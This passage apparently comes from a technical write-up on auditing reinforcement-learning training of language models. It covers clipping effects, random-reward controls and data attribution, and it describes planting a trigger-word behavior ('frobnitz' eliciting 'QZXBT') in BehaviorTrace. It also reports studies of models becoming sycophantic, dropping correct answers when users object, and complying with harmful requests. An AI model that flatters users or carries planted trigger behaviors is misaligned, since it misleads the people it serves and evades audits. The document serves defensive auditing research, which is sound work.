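Suppose rewards are random and each response has an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability. An opening phrase, treated as one token, had a probability of 0.02 under the old policy, and earlier updates on the batch have raised it to 0.025, a ratio of 1.25. The phrase gets a weight of −1.25 when the advantage is negative, but clipping sets the weight to zero when the advantage is positive. The average weight is therefore −0.625, although the average advantage is zero. A common phrase that has risen from 0.6 to 0.625 has a ratio of only 1.04, so it is not clipped, and its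 weights of +1.04 and −1.04 cancel.

An auditor who used the logged advantages would find no credit for either phrase and would miss the pressure against the rare one. Even the exact weights after clipping may not predict how each phrase's frequency changes, since the two OLMo checkpoints changed differently when trained on the same responses and rewards.

### A control run on random reward

An auditor can find out how much a behavior would have changed without an informative reward by repeating the run from the same checkpoint with random rewards. The prompts, optimizer, clipping settings and number of updates should stay the same. Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are independent of the prompts, responses and training history, they carry no information about which responses are correct. By the same reasoning, they carry no information about which responses contain flattery or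 any other behavior.

Replacing the real rewards with coin flips may also change the sizes of the advantages and how many groups have the same reward for every response. For example, if a model usually solves a problem, its real rewards are nearly all 1, but coin flips would make about half of them 0. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to each prompt avoids this. The shuffled rewards can still affect how much each prompt counts, but they don't favor any kind of response to it.

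One control run isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs. At one OLMo checkpoint, four of eight random-reward runs ended with accuracy between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, and the other four did much worse. If the reward made no difference, there would still be a one in nine chance that a real run increased flattery more than all eight control runs did. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 19 control runs. Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight GPUs, so 19 would take about 152 GPU-days for a model of only 7 billion parameters.

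Shorter control runs use less compute but can miss slow changes. With random rewards, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more often at first, then gradually less often as it got better at solving problems in words, so the difference in code use between this run and a control could have opposite signs early and late in training.

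If flattery rises by similar amounts in the real run and the controls, the auditor has no good evidence that the reward caused the rise. If it rises far more in the real run, the information in the reward probably contributed, but the comparison doesn't show whether the scorer favored flattery itself or something that accompanied it.

A random-reward control also can't separate clipping from other causes, such as length normalization, the optimizer, adaptation to the prompt format and chance. A second set of random-reward runs without clipping can help, but removing clipping may make training unstable, and avoiding it by making only one update per batch changes the number of updates. Copying a checkpoint with its optimizer state and changing only the clipping for one update is a cleaner test, but it measures only that update's effect.

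Subtracting the control's change from the real run's doesn't give the exact effect of the reward either, because the reward changes which tokens reach the clipping limits. In the clipping test on Qwen2.5-3B with the upper limit turned off, entropy rose with random rewards but fell with real ones. An auditor should therefore compare how often clipping affected the behavior's tokens in the two runs before assuming that it had the same effect in both.

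## Tracing a behavior to the rollouts that taught it

A random-reward control changes every reward in a run at once, so it can't show which rollouts made flattery more common. To find those, an auditor needs the training contribution of each rollout $z$, which is

$$C(z)=f(\theta)-f(\theta_{-z})$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_{-z}$ are the final weights of runs with and without $z$, and $f$ is the rate of flattery on a fixed set of test prompts. Researchers call this comparison leave-one-out. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for reinforcement learning, with the opposite sign. Of the four quantities, this one is closest to what people usually mean by "this rollout taught the model to flatter", but it is also the hardest to measure.

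### Removing a rollout from a run

In GRPO, an auditor can leave out a rollout either after or before calculating the group's advantages. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, with an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. If the auditor drops the correct response from the gradient but keeps the other advantages, the update still makes the wrong responses less likely. If the auditor drops it before calculating the group average, the remaining rewards are all 0, so their advantages are also 0 and the prompt has no effect on the model. Liu and colleagues study PPO and remove the rollout from a gradient step, which corresponds to dropping it after the advantages are calculated.

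A bigger difficulty is that the later training data depend on the model. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) calls this a circular dependency. If an early rollout earns a reward for a compliment, the next batch will contain slightly more compliments for the trainer to reward. The early rollout therefore affects the final model both through the weights and through the rollouts the model samples later. Repeating the run with the recorded later rollouts captures only the first effect, so the auditor has to generate new rollouts to capture both.

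Removing one rollout also has a tiny effect, while two runs with the same data can differ noticeably by chance. Sheng and colleagues archived a run with about four million rollouts, so measuring every rollout's contribution would take about four million more runs, even without repeating any to average out the noise. Attribution methods instead try to estimate the contributions from gradients.

### Scoring rollouts within one round

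A small change in the weights changes $f$ by approximately the inner product of that change with the gradient of $f$. TracIn, an attribution method for supervised learning, uses this to estimate what each training example did. Hu and colleagues adapt it to PPO, where a round consists of collecting rollouts and then training on them. Their score for a record $z_i$ is

$$I_i=\sum_j \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\ \nabla L(\theta_j,z_i)\big\rangle$$

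where $L$ is PPO's objective for that record and the sum covers the gradient steps in the round that used it. A positive score means that training on the record pushed $f$ up. If $f$ is the log-probability of a flattering reply, even a rollout with no flattery in it can have a high score.

Hu and colleagues used the scores to study how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the top-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, the top-scoring records came mostly from situations similar to the one under study. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and largely noise, so an auditor who looked only at the final rounds would have missed how the behavior formed.

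Hu and colleagues also looked for the records that most reduced expected reward. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, many of these records had advantages with the wrong sign, judging by repeated simulations from the same point. When they removed the records with negative scores and repeated a single round, the policy consistently earned more reward. This is reasonable evidence that the scores are useful for finding harmful records within a round. It doesn't show which records shaped the final policy, and they acknowledge that their framework lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation.

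Researchers have mostly used these scores to choose training data. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) compare the gradient from each language-model rollout with the gradient from a set of human-preferred solutions, and discard rollouts whose gradients point the other way. This improved accuracy on most of their math, physics and social reasoning tests. But discarding generally unhelpful rollouts can improve training even if the scores don't identify which rollouts taught the model a particular behavior.

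### Carrying influence across rounds

The effect of a record can reverse over time. In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful within a round but improved the policy several rounds later. Their estimator, RL-IF, follows the effect of removing a record through the rest of the run:

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

Here $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ is the estimated difference in the weights after gradient step $j$ of round $t$. It starts as the missing contribution of the removed record. At each later step, $A$ adjusts the difference for the curvature of the loss, which can shrink or amplify it. $B$ multiplies the difference in the weights at the start of round $t$, because a slightly different policy would have generated that round's rollouts. It reweights the recorded rollouts according to how much their probabilities would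 have changed, much as an importance weight does. The $B$ term is absent in the record's own round because the policy sampled those rollouts before the record could affect the weights. The inner product of the final difference with the gradient of $f$ gives the estimated effect.

Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each, and for every subset they repeated two rounds of training 32 times with newly sampled rollouts. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. The FrozenLake column comes from a different test, where they removed individual records and calculated an ordinary correlation.

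| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. That might be enough to filter out a batch's worst records, but an auditor couldn't rely on it to identify which rollouts taught a behavior.

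The sampling term made almost no difference for the robots, but there were only two rounds, so the removed records could affect sampling just once. The term seemed to help in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was higher and the loss less curved, although the correlations there were noisy. It could also matter for a rare behavior in a language model. If the model writes a certain exploit once in a thousand rollouts, removing the first rewarded example could delay the second by many batches or prevent it. RL-IF assumes that small changes have proportionally small effects, so it would probably underestimate this effect.

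Both methods also assume plain gradient descent, while most language-model training uses AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this assumption affects accuracy in supervised training. For Llama 3.2-1B at a low learning rate, estimates that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.33 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.67 for a version derived for AdamW. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28. Errors also accumulate over the training steps that follow a rollout, so estimates are least reliable for early rollouts, which may be the ones that started the behavior.

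### BehaviorTrace: a behavior with a known cause

An attribution method is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore planted a known behavior, which was to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz". Nautiyal released the experiment as BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in reinforcement learning.

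Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ten examples, because the model needed some tendency to write "QZXBT" before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. The model then trained for 1,000 GRPO steps. During the first 200, each rollout that contained "QZXBT" had a 50 percent chance of receiving a bonus of 8. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known cause of the behavior. In three runs that differed only in random seed, the final model wrote the word for 100, 40 and 70 percent of 20 test prompts.

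An earlier experiment had checked that such rollouts teach the behavior, using nearly the same setup but with the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random did not change it. A drop of 0.15 is only three of 20 test prompts, but a net loss of 16 out of 60 across the seeds, against zero for the controls, is convincing. The control is less informative for the first seed, where the model apparently wrote the word for every test prompt, because a slightly weaker habit could have given the same score.

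### Gradient size and fluency

Nautiyal then tested whether attribution could find the boosted rollouts. The first test compressed each training step's gradient to 65,536 numbers and gave every rollout in the step the same score. For a run with $K$ boosted rollouts, the measure was the share of the $K$ highest-scoring rollouts that were boosted.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
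| Best method that used the behavior | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Highest possible score | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients (second row), which uses no information about the behavior, did as well or better on two of the three seeds.

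This happened because the bonus made rewards differ within groups that would otherwise have contributed nothing to the gradient, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something. Among early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about 0.03 of chance, because boosted and ordinary rollouts in the same step had identical scores.

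Gradient size can also distort scores for individual rollouts. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, score a rollout by the average inner product of its gradient with all the gradients in its mini-batch, including its own. In a mini-batch of eight, a rollout whose gradient has a squared length of 16 adds 2 to its own score, which can hide a conflict with the other seven. Leaving out the rollout's own gradient fixes this and improved training in most of their experiments.

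Nautiyal's second test scored rollouts individually. The training logs contained only hashes of the text, so the test used new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. It measured how often a response with the planted word scored higher than a response without it from the same group. The rate expected by chance is 0.5.

At that checkpoint, between 82 and 93 percent of responses contained the word, so a response without it tended to have a low probability under the model. Ranking responses by average log-probability per token, which Nautiyal calls fluency, did at least as well as every gradient method on the same set of responses. On one seed, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best direction-based method 0.669.

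The next table shows the results adjusted for fluency, with 95 percent intervals. "Direction" compares the direction of a rollout's gradient with that of the behavior, ignoring the gradient's size.

| Seed | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

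Nautiyal decided beforehand that direction had to clearly beat both chance and size, and it didn't on any seed. Seed 1 came closest with 0.624, but a second set of responses from the same checkpoint gave 0.526, which is compatible with chance. An interval calculated from one set of responses doesn't cover variation between sets, so someone with a single set could have reached either conclusion.

These tests may slightly understate the accuracy of a good attribution method, because they count only rollouts with the planted word as correct answers. A boosted rollout's siblings could also have contributed to the behavior, as the plain, wrong responses did in the flattery example. The random removals suggest this effect was small here, but testing it would require removing the siblings specifically.

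The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word, and all the scores for individual rollouts come from one stage of training. Only the direction method was tested with the fluency adjustment, so other attribution methods might do better. The results are a good reason to distrust attribution scores without these controls, but they don't show that attribution can't work.

### A signal in individual tokens

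Nautiyal did find one consistent signal. The gradient computed on only the planted word's tokens pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from other occurrences of the word in the model's responses. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on the three seeds, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are the same. When Nautiyal instead built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. An auditor should therefore build the target from responses where the behavior actually occurred.

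The signal probably disappears in the gradient of a whole response because the word is only a few tokens long. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar dilution in supervised training. They fine-tuned models on invented facts and tried to identify which documents had taught each fact. In one test, a simple gradient method found 1 percent of the right documents when it averaged over every token, and 30 percent when it used only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

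The method found all of the documents when the loss used to calculate gradients was also changed. The gradient of a token's log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it nearly vanishes when the model is confident. The changed loss removes this factor. Policy gradients contain the same factor, so a well-learned phrase may have small gradients even if it is the behavior being audited. But a score without the factor no longer describes the update that the code applied, so an auditor should check it by retraining.

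### Why a planted behavior is an easier test

The cause of a planted word is already known. Nautiyal points out that searching the rollouts for the word and checking the advantage of each match would nearly identify the boosted ones without computing gradients. Attribution would be more valuable for a behavior like sycophancy, because the rollouts that teach it may not look sycophantic.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studied such a case in OLMo 3, an open model. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12 percent of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32 percent of the time afterward. DPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Of the roughly 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving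 in to a false correction.

The researchers then removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to the behavior, but this barely reduced it. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce it in full. Leave-one-out would therefore give almost every pair a contribution near zero, even though the pairs together account for the whole rise.

The cause could still be traced to how the developers had built the dataset. In about half of the pairs, a larger model wrote the preferred response and a smaller, much less sycophantic one wrote the rejected response. Training on those pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6 percent. An auditor may therefore learn more from removing or reversing an entire source of data than from ranking individual examples.

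Some behaviors that nobody planted are easier to trace. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines an earlier OLMo model that began to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on this behavior with its activity on each training pair. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 pairs reduced the harmful responses by 63 percent. In the top matches, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so here the cause did resemble the behavior.

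Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested both kinds of behavior in supervised fine-tuning. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly, with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half the mixture. After random removal, 13.9 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 12.2 percent when a gradient-based method chose what to remove and 0 percent when a language model read the examples and chose. But on ordinary fine-tuning data, removing the 10 percent of examples most strongly linked to a behavior worked no better than random removal for most behaviors. Refusal was the main exception. For instance, the model still told users that their feelings were valid after the examples most strongly linked to that behavior were removed.

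Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had given the model an assistant persona with many of these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning data can bring it out. They found that most of the habits also appeared after training only on coding problems, which supports this explanation.

None of these three studies used online reinforcement learning, where rewards might concentrate a behavior's causes in fewer examples. They do show that success in tracing a planted behavior is weak evidence that a method can trace a diffuse one. A useful intermediate test would reward a broad trait, such as a flattering tone, in a random subset of rollouts. Auditors would know the cause but could not find the behavior with a text search.

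### Comparison with off-policy estimation

Attribution scores individual rollouts using their gradients, so the auditor must have saved the gradients or have the checkpoints to recompute them. Off-policy estimation measures how a behavior relates to reward. It requires sampling probabilities, although the simplest comparisons require only behavior scores. It can't identify which rollouts taught the model to flatter, but it doesn't require the auditor to predict what the optimizer did with each gradient.

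Attribution's main advantage is that it can trace effects from one prompt to another, such as the spread of goblins to responses without the Nerdy prompt. An attribution method could in principle score each Nerdy rollout by its effect on goblins in those responses, but the scores would need to be tested by retraining.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by first using the Price equation to find which updates made flattery more common. The auditor can then return to a checkpoint from just before those updates and do several short retraining runs without the suspected rollouts. Comparison runs should remove the same number of other rollouts from the same updates, with similar gradient sizes. Otherwise, the suspected rollouts might seem important only because they had larger gradients.

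BehaviorTrace ends in a checklist of six controls for attribution studies, and an off-policy audit should adopt most of them in some form.

| Control in BehaviorTrace | Use in an off-policy audit |
|---|---|
| Compare with gradient size alone | Shuffle the behavior labels among responses to the same prompt, and check that the estimated effect disappears |
| Check how far above chance a method could score | Calculate the smallest effect the log could detect, given its effective sample size |
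| Make sure the gradients include the behavior's parameters | Not needed, because the estimates don't use gradients |
| Build targets from real occurrences | Test the behavior classifier on responses from the run, not on invented examples |
| Compare with fluency | Check whether responses with the behavior also have higher average log-probabilities |
| Use several seeds and sets of responses | Repeat any estimate that relies on newly sampled responses |

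An audit of one finished model concerns only what happened in that run, so it doesn't need runs with other seeds. Those runs matter for testing whether the same training recipe would reinforce the behavior again, or whether the audit method is reliable.

If a scorer prefers fluent text, fluency can confound the reward effect, so the auditor should adjust for it. But once most responses flatter, a response without flattery has a low log-probability for that reason alone, and fully adjusting for log-probability would remove part of the effect under study. The auditor can reduce this problem by calculating log-probabilities only for tokens outside the flattering passages, though the flattery can still affect the probabilities of later tokens.

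Nautiyal's setup could also test the off-policy estimators. Half of the rollouts, chosen at random, were eligible for the bonus of 8, so writing "QZXBT" raised the expected reward by exactly 4 during the first 200 steps. A doubly robust estimate from those steps should recover the 4. The test would need a new run that saves the text, rewards and sampling probabilities.
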